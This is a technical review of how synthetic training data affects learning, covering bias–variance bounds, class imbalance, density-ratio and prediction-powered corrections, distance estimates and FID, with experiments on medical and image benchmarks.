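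The paper describes this bound as U-shaped in w, but that is true only when, at w = 1, the bias term wW₂ exceeds the power in the last term. The power contains W₂ raised to an exponent below 1, so when W₂ is small enough, the power is larger and the bound keeps falling until w = 1, even though the generator is imperfect. For instance, with k = 10, W₂ = 0.01 and all constants equal to 1, the bias term is at most 0.01 and the power is at least 0.46. The theorem shows how a trade-off can arise, but choosing w to minimize the bound could still lead someone to ignore the real data.

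### The U-shape in practice

The clearest experimental support comes from Shidani and colleagues, who trained a network to outline lesions in brain scans of people with multiple sclerosis. They used 100 real scans (about 4,500 image slices) and between 0.25 and 8 times as many synthetic slices from a diffusion model. The validation loss fell until there were about two synthetic slices per real one, then rose. Adding more real scans instead always helped.

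Stopping the generator's denoising process early made the generator worse in a controlled way by leaving noise in the images. As more noise remained, the U-shape became sharper and the best number of synthetic slices fell.

On CIFAR-10, with 500 real images, the effect of adding synthetic images depended on the generator. Accuracy kept rising over the whole range tested with the best generator, but levelled off or fell with poorer ones. The trend also differed between classes because the generator produced better images of some classes than others, so a synthetic-to-real ratio chosen for overall accuracy may be wrong for a particular class.

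In both experiments, the diffusion model was trained on real images that the downstream model never saw. For the scans, these were the rest of the data from one of the two research organizations that supplied the dataset. The synthetic images therefore contained information from outside the downstream model's real data, so a ratio of two may be far too high for a generator fitted only to the same 100 scans.

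Synthetic data can deserve more weight when the real sample comes from a population other than the target. In a further test, the real training scans came from one organization and the validation scans from the other, whose data had also trained the generator. Adding clean synthetic scans improved the results substantially, but adding real scans from the first organization worked better than adding noisy synthetic ones. The corresponding bound has an extra term, (1 − w) times the Wasserstein distance between the two real populations, so the choice depends on which source is closer to the target.

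### Why a formula can't replace the search

Shidani and colleagues tried using the kernel formula to choose the ratio for the brain scans without training at many ratios. They estimated Q as 0.85 from the difference between the average frequency spectra of real and synthetic images, and estimated r from how quickly the spectrum falls with frequency. They set σ to the spread of the data, 251.4 in the original pixel units. The formula gave a ratio of 1.958, close to the observed 2.

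When the same images were rescaled to unit variance, as is common before training, the formula gave a synthetic-to-real ratio of 0.12. With 4,500 real slices, that reduces the number of synthetic slices from about 8,800 to 540. Changing the units of the pixels doesn't change what the network can learn from them, so a valid rule would give the same ratio both times.

They acknowledge this sensitivity as a limitation. The agreement at 1.958 also shouldn't be taken as confirmation, because σ² in the theorem is the variance of the label noise, not of the images, and because the formula leaves out a constant factor and so doesn't predict a specific number. Relying on the formula would replace the full search, which takes 222 GPU-hours, with one 36-hour training run, but the formula isn't reliable enough for that. It is more useful for qualitative predictions, such as that the best amount of synthetic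 data is smaller when the generator is worse.

One rule of thumb is to use one to two synthetic examples per real one, which is a sensible starting point for a search when the generator is good.

### Imbalanced classes

When people generate examples only for a rare class, they often add enough to make the two classes the same size. With 1,000 common and 50 rare examples, that means adding 950. This removes the imbalance term described earlier, but Ma and Zhang (2026) show in *Synthetic Augmentation in Imbalanced Learning* that it does not always minimize the balanced risk (the average of the risks on the two classes), because the generator's bias also shifts the trained model.

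They write the total shift in the gradient, at the best balanced model, as the sum of two vectors:

(common share − ½) × u + (synthetic share) × v.

The shares are fractions of the training set. The vector u is the gradient of the common-class risk minus that of the rare-class risk, and captures the effect of wrong proportions. The vector v is the gradient of the synthetic risk minus that of the real rare-class risk, and captures the generator's error. The bias in the excess risk grows with the squared length of the sum of the u and v terms. Equal class sizes make the u term zero but do not change the v term.

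If u and v point in the same or opposite directions, some other number of synthetic examples makes them cancel. With n₀ common and n₁ rare examples, and ρ for the length of v divided by the length of u, that number is

(n₀ − n₁)/(1 − 2ρ)

when they point the same way, provided ρ is below ½, and (n₀ − n₁)/(1 + 2ρ) when they are opposed. Even at ρ = 0.1, the best number is 25% above or 17% below the number needed for equal class sizes.

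One of their examples uses two-dimensional Gaussian data. The common class is centred at (0, 0) and the rare class at (1, 0), but the generator centres its examples at (0.5, 0). The model is linear, with no intercept and squared loss. The two effects cancel at 4(n₀ − n₁) synthetic examples, which is 3,800 for the sample above. With that many, the excess risk tends to zero as the samples grow in proportion. With 950, it stays at about 0.016, compared with a lowest possible risk of 0.333. If the generator's error is at right angles to u, as with synthetic examples centred at (1, 1), no number of synthetic examples removes the bias as long as they remain a fixed share of the data.

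This cancellation is fragile because it relies on one error offsetting another, and nobody knows u and v in advance. But it explains why the best number may be well above or below equality for no obvious reason.

In some problems, imbalance does little harm. Suppose the two classes have opposite centres and the same noise, and the model is again linear with no intercept, this time predicting +½ for one class and −½ for the other. Reversing the signs of a common example's features and label makes it as useful as a rare example. A large common class is then enough to determine the model, so u is zero and synthetic data can only add bias. Ma and Zhang simulated this with 2,000 common and 100 rare examples. Realistic generators, including the popular SMOTE method, which interpolates between neighbouring rare examples, failed to reduce the excess risk and usually increased it. Only fresh draws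 from the true rare class reduced it.

### Tuning the number on validation data

Ma and Zhang propose tuning the number of synthetic examples, a method they call validation-tuned synthetic size. For each multiplier γ in a range around 1, they generate γ(n₀ − n₁) synthetic examples, train the model, and compute the validation loss separately for each class. They then choose the γ with the lowest average of the two losses. The range should include zero, because in the symmetric simulation, where synthetic data couldn't help, the procedure usually chose a γ of zero or close to it.

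They tested the procedure on records of 50,857 hospital admissions, predicting death in hospital, sepsis and septic shock. Each outcome occurred in 5% to 11% of admissions. The best γ was sometimes below 1 and sometimes above it, depending on the outcome, generator and classifier. For predicting death with a support vector machine, it was often between 0.4 and 0.6. Tuning γ worked about as well as using the best fixed value in each case, and didn't require knowing that value beforehand.

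The experiments compare synthetic data with the untreated, imbalanced sample. A simpler alternative to synthetic data is to give each real rare example n₀/n₁ times the weight of a common one. This also makes the first vector zero, and it adds no generator bias because it uses no generator. However, the sampling error is larger, since a few examples carry half of the weight. Reweighting is easy to try, and a generator is worth using only if it beats reweighting on validation data.

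### A procedure

The theory is most useful for deciding what to search over, and real held-out data are the best guide to the final choice. For ridge regression, Jain and colleagues prove that when the samples are large, choosing w from a grid by validation error gets close to the lowest error any weight could give.

1. Set aside real validation and test examples before fitting the generator. A generator that has seen the validation examples may reproduce them, which makes heavy use of synthetic data look better than it is.
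2. Train on the remaining real data alone, with ordinary regularization and augmentation properly tuned. This is the baseline, w = 0.
3. Generate as many synthetic examples as the budget allows, and train at weights such as 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.35, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.
4. Repeat with a quarter and a sixteenth as many synthetic examples, to find out whether the large set was necessary.
5. Choose the combination with the lowest validation loss. If several are too close to separate, take the one with the smallest weight.
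6. Retrain on the training and validation data together at the chosen weight, and use the test set once.

For imbalanced classes, γ replaces m in the grid, and the reweighted real sample joins the baseline.

This procedure has a guarantee that requires no assumptions about the generator. The grid contains 22 models, including the baseline. For a loss between 0 and 1 and 1,000 validation examples, there is at least a 95% probability that the risk of the model chosen in step 5 is at most 0.12 above that of the best model in the grid. With 10,000 examples, the bound is 0.04. The guarantee also holds for a fitted generator, because the validation examples were not used in training. Choosing the wrong model typically adds much less risk than these bounds allow, but validation noise is still a constraint. At an error rate of 10%, the standard error of the validation estimate is about 1 percentage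 point with 1,000 examples and 3 points with 100.

Holding out data also leaves less for training. In the Gaussian example, holding out 20 of the 100 real examples raises the lowest achievable excess risk from 0.068 to 0.078, which is still better than using all 100 without synthetic data. Retraining on all 100 with the best weight for 80 real examples, 0.37, lowers the excess risk to 0.069, recovering nearly all of the loss. With very small samples, cross-validation makes better use of the data if the generator is refit within each fold.

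### Signs of too much synthetic data

The clearest sign that synthetic data has too much influence is that error on held-out real data rises while error on held-out synthetic data keeps falling. The model is then learning features of G that P doesn't share. If lowering w while keeping m fixed reverses the rise, the weight was too high, and there is no need to discard any synthetic examples.

Another sign is that the mixture performs almost the same as a model trained on synthetic data alone, and adding real examples hardly changes it. Under plain pooling, this happens as the error approaches the bias floor. It is easy to miss if you compare the mixture only with a model trained on the real data, because the mixture may still be slightly better than that model but much worse than it would be at a lower synthetic weight.

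Average error can hide the damage when the generator handles some classes or groups poorly, as in the CIFAR-10 experiment. Checking each class's error separately will usually reveal it, though these estimates are noisier because each class has fewer validation examples.

If the error rises with m while w stays fixed, the more likely causes are validation noise or a training run that was too short for the larger dataset. Distribution bias is probably not the cause, because more examples from the same generator don't change the mixture distribution when w is fixed, and they should reduce the sampling error.

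## Correcting the bias instead of accepting it

Lowering the synthetic weight limits the damage from a biased generator, but the bias remains. Estimating the bias and subtracting it would make it safe to give the synthetic data a large weight, but the real sample is usually too small to estimate the bias well.

In the Gaussian mean problem, the natural estimate of the generator's shift is the synthetic average minus the real average. Subtracting this from the synthetic average gives back the real average, so the synthetic data contribute nothing. Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators*, explain the general reason: when the two estimates are independent, the variance of their difference is the sum of their variances, so the bias is at least as hard to estimate as the target. With 100 real and 1,000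 synthetic examples, the estimated shift has an expected squared error of 0.11, compared with 0.10 for the real average. By Stein's paradox, a different estimator can reduce the total error in three or more dimensions, but the error in any single coordinate may not improve.

Correcting the bias can work better than accepting it if the problem has extra structure. The density ratio between real and synthetic data may be known, a plentiful class may have the same bias as a scarce one, or real inputs may be plentiful when only labels are scarce.

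### Reweighting by the density ratio

If G covers P and the density ratio r = dP/dG is known, weighting the synthetic examples by r recovers R_P for every model, so D falls to zero. The spam generator, for example, produces too few two-link emails. On its output, "flag nothing" has a risk of 0.35 and "at least two" a risk of 0.40. Reweighting changes these to 0.45 and 0.30, their values on real mail, so "at least two" correctly has the lower risk.

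Reweighting increases the sampling error, because a few examples get much of the weight. Let ρ be the average of r² over synthetic examples. *Importance Sampling* (2015) proves that for any function with values between −1 and 1, the reweighted average of m examples has a mean squared error of at most 4ρ/m. The effective sample size is therefore about m/ρ. For the spam generator, ρ is 1.89, so 180 synthetic emails have an effective sample size of about 95.

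In the Gaussian example, ρ equals e^(δ²), which is 1.22. With 1,000 coordinates instead of ten, each still shifted by 0.14, δ² would be 20 and ρ would be about 5 × 10⁸. A billion synthetic examples would then be about as useful as two real ones. The increase comes from the larger total shift rather than the number of coordinates, since ρ would still be 1.22 if only ten of the 1,000 were shifted.

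Usually nobody knows r, and a learned ratio r̂ leaves some bias. For a loss between 0 and M, Enabe and Provasi (2026), in *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift*, limit the remaining risk gap to M times the average of |r̂ − r| over synthetic examples. If r̂ averages 1, as the true ratio does, half of that is enough, and the bias term in the excess risk bound becomes

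wM × (average of |r̂ − r|).

Adding synthetic data does not reduce this term. Unweighted training sets r̂ = 1, which gives the total variation bound again. Reweighting therefore improves the bound only if r̂ is closer to r than 1 is.

For the spam generator, the average of |r̂ − r| is 0.40 without reweighting. Estimating the ratio from the link counts of 20 real emails reduces this average only to about 0.30, while using 2,000 reduces it to about 0.03. The emails don't need labels because the ratio depends only on the number of links. With 2,000 emails, the bias term is below 0.05, which is the excess risk of the second-best rule, so unlimited synthetic data would lead to the best rule.

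Without such extra data, the original obstacle returns. In the Gaussian example, log r is a linear function whose slope is the difference between the two means, so learning r requires learning the shift. Enabe and Provasi's method can reweight the synthetic data so that the averages of chosen quantities match those of the real data. If those quantities are the coordinates, the reweighted synthetic mean equals the real mean.

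A ratio based on inputs alone also can't correct wrong labels. The generator that labels 70% of one-link emails as spam produces the right distribution of inputs, so the ratio is 1 everywhere and the excess risk stays at 0.05. In Enabe and Provasi's tests on tabular data, one of their guarantees failed, and it failed most on the data splits where the labels had shifted most.

### Learned ratios in practice

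*Bias Correction of Learned Generative Models using Likelihood-Free Importance Weighting* (Grover, Song and colleagues, 2019) estimates the ratio by training a classifier to tell real examples from generated ones. If the classifier gives an example a probability c of being real, the estimated ratio is c/(1 − c), adjusted for the sizes of the two samples. The paper tests this method on Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters with more than 1,600 classes and 20 examples of each.

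| Training data | Accuracy without reweighting | Accuracy with reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 66.0% | – |
| Generated only | 44.3% | 44.8% |
| Real and generated | 66.0% | 68.2% |

Reweighting made the generated images useful as a supplement, but it barely improved training on generated images alone, so most of the bias probably remained. Grover and colleagues describe the method as reducing bias, not eliminating it. The classifier gave low weights to some reasonable characters, perhaps because of artefacts such as a tiny blurred speck. Odunlami and colleagues' classifier separated real from generated images almost perfectly, so it would give nearly every generated image a weight close to zero. Raising each weight to a power between 0 and 1 makes the weights less extreme but restores part of the bias.

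Errors in the weights also affect the trained model, and the effect depends on the learning algorithm. *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (Cortes, Mohri and colleagues, 2008) analyses this effect using a version of stability that measures how much a model changes when the weights change. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) cites evidence that reweighting can be fragile even when the shift looks minor.

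Even exact weights may have little effect on a deep network. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights matter early in training but lose influence if the network can separate the training examples by class. A network that fits every example has almost no loss left to reweight. Penalizing large parameters restored some of the effect. Wang and Chatterji (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attribute the problem to the loss function rather than the network's size. They show that the weights regain their influence if the loss for confident correct predictions falls off polynomially instead of exponentially, as it does with cross-entropy.

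### Borrowing the correction from a plentiful class

Suppose a fixed generator shifts the mean of every class by the same vector. We can then estimate the shift from a common class and subtract it from the synthetic average of a rare class. If the data has ten dimensions, each with variance 1, the average of 50 real examples of the rare class has an expected squared error of 10/50 = 0.20. With 1,000 real examples of the common class and unlimited synthetic data from both classes, the estimated shift has an expected squared error of 10/1,000 = 0.01. The corrected synthetic average for the rare class has the same error, however large the shift is. If the two classes' shifts differ by a squared distance η², the error becomes 0.01 + η², which is still lower than the error from the rare examples alone when η² is below 0.19.

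Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias-Corrected Data Synthesis for Imbalanced Learning*, apply this idea to the loss, so it works for classifiers as well as means:

1. Fit a generator to the rare examples and draw enough synthetic ones to make the classes equal in size.
2. Split the common examples into a generation set, about as large as the rare class, and a correction set.
3. Fit the same type of generator to the generation set and draw synthetic common examples.
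4. For each candidate model, compute its average loss on the correction set minus its average loss on the synthetic common examples.
5. Add this difference to the model's average loss on the synthetic rare examples, and minimize the resulting objective.

Step 4 gives the synthetic common examples a negative weight, so the objective may not be convex even for logistic regression. The guarantee assumes that training finds the objective's minimum.

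The correction also assumes that the bias transfers from the common class to the rare class. Let Δ₁(f) be a model's real risk minus its synthetic risk on the rare class, and Δ₀(f) the same difference on the common class. If ε is the largest gap between Δ₁(f) and Δ₀(f) over the model class, the excess balanced risk is at most 2wε plus sampling terms that shrink as one over the square root of each sample size. The weight w is the synthetic share of the balanced training set, which is 0.475 with 1,000 common and 50 rare examples. Both generators can be poor and ε still small, as long as their biases are similar for every model in the class. Without the correction, the largest value of |Δ₁(f)| replaces ε in the bound.

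Lyu and colleagues give an example in which ε is exactly zero. The two classes have opposite centres and the same spread, the generator pulls both centres toward the origin by the same factor, and the classifier is a logistic regression with no intercept. However, Ma and Zhang found that imbalance does little harm in this kind of symmetric problem, so nobody would need synthetic data for it. With an intercept, the symmetry fails and ε is no longer zero.

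Bias is harder to correct when the generators are fitted to data than when the generator is fixed, as above. A generator fitted to 50 rare examples and one fitted to 50 common examples have unrelated random errors, which depend on the examples in each sample. Subtracting one from the other removes the systematic distortion they share but adds their random errors together. In the ten-dimensional example, the corrected average has an expected squared error of 0.41, compared with 0.20 for the real rare examples alone. Using half of the common examples as the generation set lowers the corrected average's error to 0.24, but generators fitted to samples of such different sizes may distort the data differently. The theorem doesn't show the effect of the random errors separately, because ε has to cover them too.

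The bias can still be large. For SMOTE, Lyu and colleagues prove that if interpolation tends to move the loss in one direction, the bias in a model's loss is at least of order (K/n₁)^(1/d), where K is the number of neighbours used, n₁ the number of rare examples and d the number of features. With ten features and the same K, having 100 times as many rare examples lowers this bound by only 37%.

### Tests of the transferred correction

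Lyu and colleagues tested the method on 1,246 heart ultrasound images from patients with severely reduced heart function and 7,766 from other patients. They made SMOTE worse on purpose by moving its synthetic examples toward the centre of their class, and repeated each comparison 20 times. The table shows the average balanced cross-entropy on test data, where lower is better.

| Distance from class centre kept | Uncorrected | Corrected | Runs in which the correction won |
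|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (ordinary SMOTE) | 0.5705 | 0.5724 | 7 of 20 |
| 80% | 0.5759 | 0.5662 | 20 of 20 |
| 60% | 0.5798 | 0.5638 | 20 of 20 |
| 20% | 0.5820 | 0.5629 | 20 of 20 |

The correction did not help with ordinary SMOTE, but it helped consistently once the distortion was substantial. However, the researchers distorted both classes in the same way, which is what the method assumes. Oddly, the most distorted generator gave the best corrected result, better even than ordinary SMOTE. Removing bias doesn't explain this, so the correction may also act as a regularizer.

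In a simulation with 9,500 common and 500 rare examples, the correction helped less as the assumption failed. As the gap between the two classes' biases for a fixed reference model rose from 0.001 to 0.042, the correction's advantage in test loss fell from 0.0073 to 0.0041. At the largest gap, the correction moved the reference model's loss further from its true value but still improved the trained classifier, probably because the same error in every model's loss doesn't affect which model training selects.

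The same simulation also tested the simple alternative of giving the real rare examples more weight. When the assumption held best, this did about as well as the correction, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.8883 against 0.8884. Uncorrected synthetic data scored 0.8876.

### When only the labels are synthetic

Hospitals often have many real scans but few expert labels. A model can label the rest, which gives m examples with real inputs and synthetic labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, correct the errors in such labels by comparing them with the true labels on the n examples that have both. To estimate the mean label, they take the average prediction on the unlabelled inputs and add the average of (true label − prediction) on the labelled ones. This is unbiased for any predictor that is independent of the data, and its variance is

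(variance of true label − prediction)/n + (variance of prediction)/m.

Suppose there are 100 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled inputs. The labels have variance 1, the predictions have variance 0.8, and the differences between labels and predictions have variance 0.2. The variance of the estimate is then 0.2/100 + 0.8/10,000, or about 0.002, compared with 0.010 for the labelled data alone. Under squared loss, these variances are also the expected excess risks. Reaching the same variance with labelled data alone would take about 480 labels. Adding a constant error to every prediction would not change the estimate.

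This avoids the obstacle in the Gaussian problem because each true label is paired with a synthetic label for the same input. The difference between the two labels varies less than the true label does, so 100 pairs are enough to estimate the average difference accurately. Generated examples are not paired with real ones in this way.

To train a model, *PPI++* (2023) minimizes

(loss on the labelled data) + λ × (loss with synthetic labels on the unlabelled inputs − loss with synthetic labels on the labelled inputs),

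where every loss is an average and λ controls how much the synthetic labels count. For any fixed λ, the expected value of this objective is R_P, so there is no distribution bias. *Doubly Robust Self-Training* (2023) uses a similar objective and shows that the true parameter is a local minimum of it, but not of the usual objective that pools true and synthetic labels. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025), a survey, draws the same contrast.

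The correction may yield a much smaller gain for a trained model than for an estimated mean. Suppose the task is linear regression, the true relation is linear, and the predictor returns the exact average label for each input. The difference between the true and synthetic labels is then just noise. That noise is also the only source of sampling error when training on the labelled data alone, so the correction doesn't help. It can help if the model is too simple to capture the true relation, or if the predictor uses information that the model won't have.

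Adding unlabelled inputs also has a limited benefit. *Prediction-Powered Regression via Calibration* (2026) proves a lower bound on the error of any method for smooth regression problems. The bound has separate terms for the labelled and unlabelled samples, so the labelled term remains even with unlimited unlabelled inputs.

*How Synthetic Labels Improve Conformal Prediction* (2026) used the correction to train models that predict quantiles. On a dataset called Bike, it reduced the average validation risk from 0.147 to 0.103, and the corrected model was better in 93% of 30 random splits.

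### Poor predictors and mismatched inputs

A poor predictor can make the correction harmful. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) shows that with λ = 1, the corrected estimate can be less accurate than one from the labelled data alone if the variance of the predictions is more than twice their covariance with the labels. In the example above, predictions with variance 0.8 but no relation to the labels would raise the estimate's variance from 0.010 to 0.018.

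*PPI++* therefore estimates the best λ from the data, and for large samples the result is never worse than using labels alone. For small samples it can be worse, because estimating λ adds noise. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calculates this effect exactly for estimates of a mean. With Gaussian data and unlimited unlabelled inputs, the tuned correction helps only if the correlation between true and synthetic labels exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of labels. This threshold is about 0.10 for 100 labels and 0.24 for 20. Below it, the correction raises the variance, but only by about 1% with 100 labels and 5% with 20, even if the predictor is useless.

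A mismatch between the labelled and unlabelled inputs is more harmful, because it reintroduces a bias that unlimited unlabelled data can't remove. The expected objective is off by λ times the difference in average synthetic-label loss between the two sets of inputs, and the excess risk bound grows by twice the largest such error. In the mean example with λ = 1, if the average prediction is 0.1 higher on the unlabelled inputs than on the real population, the squared bias is 0.01, as large as the whole error from 100 labels alone. Such a mismatch can easily occur if the unlabelled scans come from another hospital, or if doctors chose to label the difficult cases. *Multi-Source Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) multiplies each unlabelled example's loss by the density ratio of the inputs. This removes the bias if the ratio is correct, but errors in a learned ratio can leave some bias.

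The predictor must also be independent of the labels used to correct it. If it has memorized the 100 labelled examples, its predictions match their labels exactly, so the correction is zero and the full bias of the synthetic labels remains. Sample splitting, which fits the predictor on separate examples, prevents this, as it does for fitted generators.

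## Measuring the bias and checking the assumptions

Every bound on distribution bias contains a quantity that depends on the unknown real distribution P, so using the bound requires estimating that quantity from samples. Samples can show that real and synthetic data differ by at least a certain amount. Without further assumptions, they usually can't show that the difference is small, which a guarantee requires.

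### Why samples give no upper limit

Hore and Barber (2026) prove this for the total variation distance (TV) in *Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance*. Suppose a method gives an upper limit on TV that is correct 95% of the time for every pair of distributions. If the data are continuous, the method must return 1, the largest possible value, at least 95% of the time, even when P and G are identical. This holds in one dimension and for any sample size.

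Samples from continuous distributions never repeat a value. A thousand real and a thousand synthetic numbers, all different, could come from one shared distribution, where TV is 0, or from two enormous lists of points with no entry in common, where TV is 1. The samples look the same in both cases, so a method that correctly returns 1 for the lists must also return 1 for the shared distribution.

Hore and Barber instead add random noise of a chosen size h to both kinds of data and measure the TV between the noisy versions. With 95% confidence, this "blurred" distance is at most the value computed from the samples plus a margin, which is 0.055 for 1,000 examples of each kind. If the loss lies between 0 and M and is L-Lipschitz, the risk gap is at most M times the blurred distance plus 2L times the average length of the noise. The blurred distance is therefore one of the few measures that can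 bound the bias from above using samples alone, once L is known. In high dimensions it often fails, because the samples lie so far apart that a little noise doesn't make them overlap, so the computed distance stays near 1. It works better if the data lie close to a low-dimensional subspace.

### Two lower limits from classifiers

Lower limits on TV are much easier to get. For the 0-1 loss, no model's error can differ between real and synthetic data by more than TV. So if a classifier has 10% error on real test images and 4% on generated ones, TV is at least 0.06, apart from sampling noise. This gap is also a lower limit on D, the largest risk gap over the model class, which is more relevant to training.

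Taking the largest gap over many classifiers makes the limit stronger but also picks out the luckiest noise. With 36 classifiers, 10,000 real test images and 5,000 generated ones, subtracting 0.033 from the largest gap gives a limit that holds with 95% confidence. (This correction allows for any error rate, so it is cautious when errors are rare.)

The other approach is to train a classifier to tell real examples from synthetic ones. Tao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance*, use the fact that

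TV ≥ 1 − 2 × (error on an equal mix of real and synthetic examples).

The two sides are equal only for the best possible classifier. For the spam generator with the wrong labels, TV is 0.075, so even the best classifier would be wrong 46% of the time. A weak classifier would detect no difference, which would not show that the generator is good. Tao and colleagues prove that the estimate converges quickly to TV when both distributions are Gaussian and the classifier has the right form, but this result relies on those assumptions to make up for the missing upper limit.

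*High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (Michel and Näf, 2020) adds a correction for sampling noise. If a classifier recognizes 80% of 1,000 held-out real examples and 70% of 1,000 synthetic ones, the estimate is 0.8 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.50. Subtracting 1.645 standard errors gives a 95% lower limit of about 0.47.

They also show that the usual cutoff, a probability of 0.5, can miss a rare defect. They compare two samples of 10,000 examples, one of which has 1% of its examples drawn from a displaced cluster, so TV is just under 0.01. At a cutoff of 0.5, the classifier does no better than chance. At 0.7, it flags 75 examples from the contaminated sample and 13 from the clean one, which is clear evidence of a difference. A generator that occasionally produces a garbled image would create a similar pattern. *PolyGraph Discrepancy* (2025) describes the search over cutoffs as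 finding the largest vertical distance between the classifier's ROC curve and the diagonal that represents guessing. Choosing the cutoff on the same data requires a further correction, which Michel and Näf provide.

Such classifiers can also be too sensitive to be useful. Odunlami and colleagues trained a near-perfect one, which implies that TV is near 1, but networks trained on the same generated images did far better than the worst case.

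### Fréchet Inception Distance

Image researchers most often report the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). To compute it, they pass the real and synthetic images through a pretrained network called Inception, fit a Gaussian to each set of outputs, and measure the distance between the two Gaussians. FID estimates neither TV nor excess risk. It has no fixed maximum, and it can be zero for distributions that never overlap. It also ignores labels, so mislabelling every synthetic image would not change the score.

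Experiments confirm that FID can rank generators wrongly for training. *Beyond Realism* (Simionescu and Costa, 2026) compared image generators on CIFAR-10. The generator whose images were most useful for training ranked fourth on FID, and the one ranked third gave no measurable benefit when its images were added to real data.

Other scores are meant to measure the quality of generated images separately from their variety. Räisä and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested these scores on simple problems with known answers and found that every one failed many of the tests. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) proposes two replacements in response and applies the same tests to them.

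### The bound of Kua and Song

Kua and Song combined an excess risk bound with a large set of experiments, so their work shows how far such a bound can be taken in practice. The bound starts from the theorem of Zheng and colleagues for generators fitted to the classifier's own data. Leaving out constants and factors that depend on the failure probability, the excess risk is at most of the order of

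2wM·TV + M/√(n + m)
+ β[(1 − w)(√m + log n) + w log m]
+ (1 − w)M·S·log n + (training error).

These are the terms of that theorem with the distribution bias doubled, plus the training error, which is the average loss on the mixture. As before, β is the stability of the learning algorithm and S is the generator's sensitivity to one real example.

The training error appears because Kua and Song don't assume, as the general bound does, that training finds the model with the lowest empirical risk. They train their networks to minimize cross-entropy and keep the version with the best validation accuracy, which may not make the fewest training mistakes. Since the loss is never negative, the trained model's empirical risk exceeds the minimum by at most the training error.

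They also point out that adding synthetic data can reduce the risk by at most the excess risk of the model trained on real data alone, because no model in the class has a lower risk than the best one. If a classifier is already nearly as good as its class allows, synthetic data from any generator can improve it only slightly.

### Numbers in the bound

Suppose we have 50,000 real images and 50,000 synthetic images, the loss is at most 1, and every omitted constant is 1. The sampling term falls from 1/√50,000 = 0.0045 to 1/√100,000 = 0.0032, a reduction of about 0.0013. The weight w is 1/2, so the distribution term equals TV. If we ignore the other terms, the bound improves only when TV is below 0.0013. With unlimited synthetic images, the threshold is still 0.0022.

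Nobody could confirm that a generator meets this condition. For a classifier with an error rate of around 5%, detecting a gap of 0.0013 between its error rates on real and synthetic images would take about 150,000 test images of each kind. Even finding no gap would not prove that TV is below the threshold, because the gap is only a lower bound on TV.

The terms we ignored are worse. With β = 1, the general limit under the 0-1 loss, the stability terms alone exceed 100.

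### Design of the experiments

Kua and Song used four standard image benchmarks (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and two medical image datasets (DermaMNIST for skin and BloodMNIST for blood cells). They trained four generators on each dataset: a variational autoencoder (VAE), two diffusion-type models (DDPM and VP-SDE) and a flow-matching model, which learns to move noise to data along simple paths. They then trained four classifiers on the mixtures of real and synthetic data, using two convolutional networks (ResNet-18 and ConvNeXt-V2) and two transformers (ViT and Swin-T).

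Kua and Song trained every generator and classifier without outside data. They used 0.2 to 8 synthetic images per real image, with plain pooling. In a separate series, they kept only 20% to 80% of the real images and retrained every generator on what remained. The reported accuracies are averages over three classifier runs, but each generator was trained only once, so a method could look poor because of one unlucky generator run.

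They also included a baseline without a generator, which added the same number of real images that had been rotated, shifted or otherwise altered once before training began. This baseline controls for the number of training steps, which grew with the training set because the number of passes through it was fixed. Adding eight synthetic images per real one meant nine times as many steps.

### Estimated discrepancies

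For each generator, Kua and Song computed the largest gap between real and synthetic test error over 36 classifiers.

| Dataset | VAE | DDPM | VP-SDE | Flow matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| DermaMNIST | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
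| BloodMNIST | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The estimates of 0.01 and 0.03 are no larger than, or close to, the noise correction described above, so they don't clearly show any difference. In other cases the true distance may be far higher than the estimate, as it is for DermaMNIST. Its largest class makes up 67% of the real images, but Kua and Song generated equal numbers for all seven classes. This mismatch alone puts TV above 0.5, but the classifiers detected at most 0.40.

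The discrepancy estimates in the table also rank the MNIST generators differently from FID. The VAE has the worst FID of the four (20.9, against 8.0 or less for the others) but ties for the smallest estimated discrepancy.

### What happened to accuracy

On five of the six datasets, generators with a larger estimated discrepancy tended to help less. The exception was Fashion-MNIST, where the estimates were close together and synthetic data made little difference. The pattern was clearest on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where the VAE had by far the largest estimates and gave the smallest gains. The table shows percent test accuracy on CIFAR-100 with one added image per real image.

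| Classifier | Real only | With VAE images | With the best of the other three generators | With transformed real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 76.66 | 72.62 | 75.93 | 76.85 |
| ViT | 58.69 | 58.97 | 63.07 | 61.29 |
| Swin-T | 58.66 | 58.63 | 64.47 | 61.41 |
| ConvNeXt-V2 | 41.92 | 42.48 | 51.43 | 46.55 |

ResNet-18, the most accurate classifier without synthetic data, was the only one that became less accurate with every generator. ConvNeXt-V2, the least accurate, gained the most, reaching 66.41% accuracy with eight VP-SDE images per real one. We would expect this from the limit on the benefit, though a weak classifier may also have gained from the extra training steps.

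Kua and Song report that traditional augmentation also reached most of the largest gains when given the same number of training steps. In the table, it trails the best generator for three of the four classifiers, so the generators did provide some benefit beyond traditional augmentation there. On MNIST, traditional augmentation beat all four generators for every classifier at the same ratio. On DermaMNIST, with eight added images per real one, it raised the average accuracy of all four classifiers, although its FID was 132.5, far worse than any generator's. Traditional augmentation requires no generator, so it makes sense to try it first.

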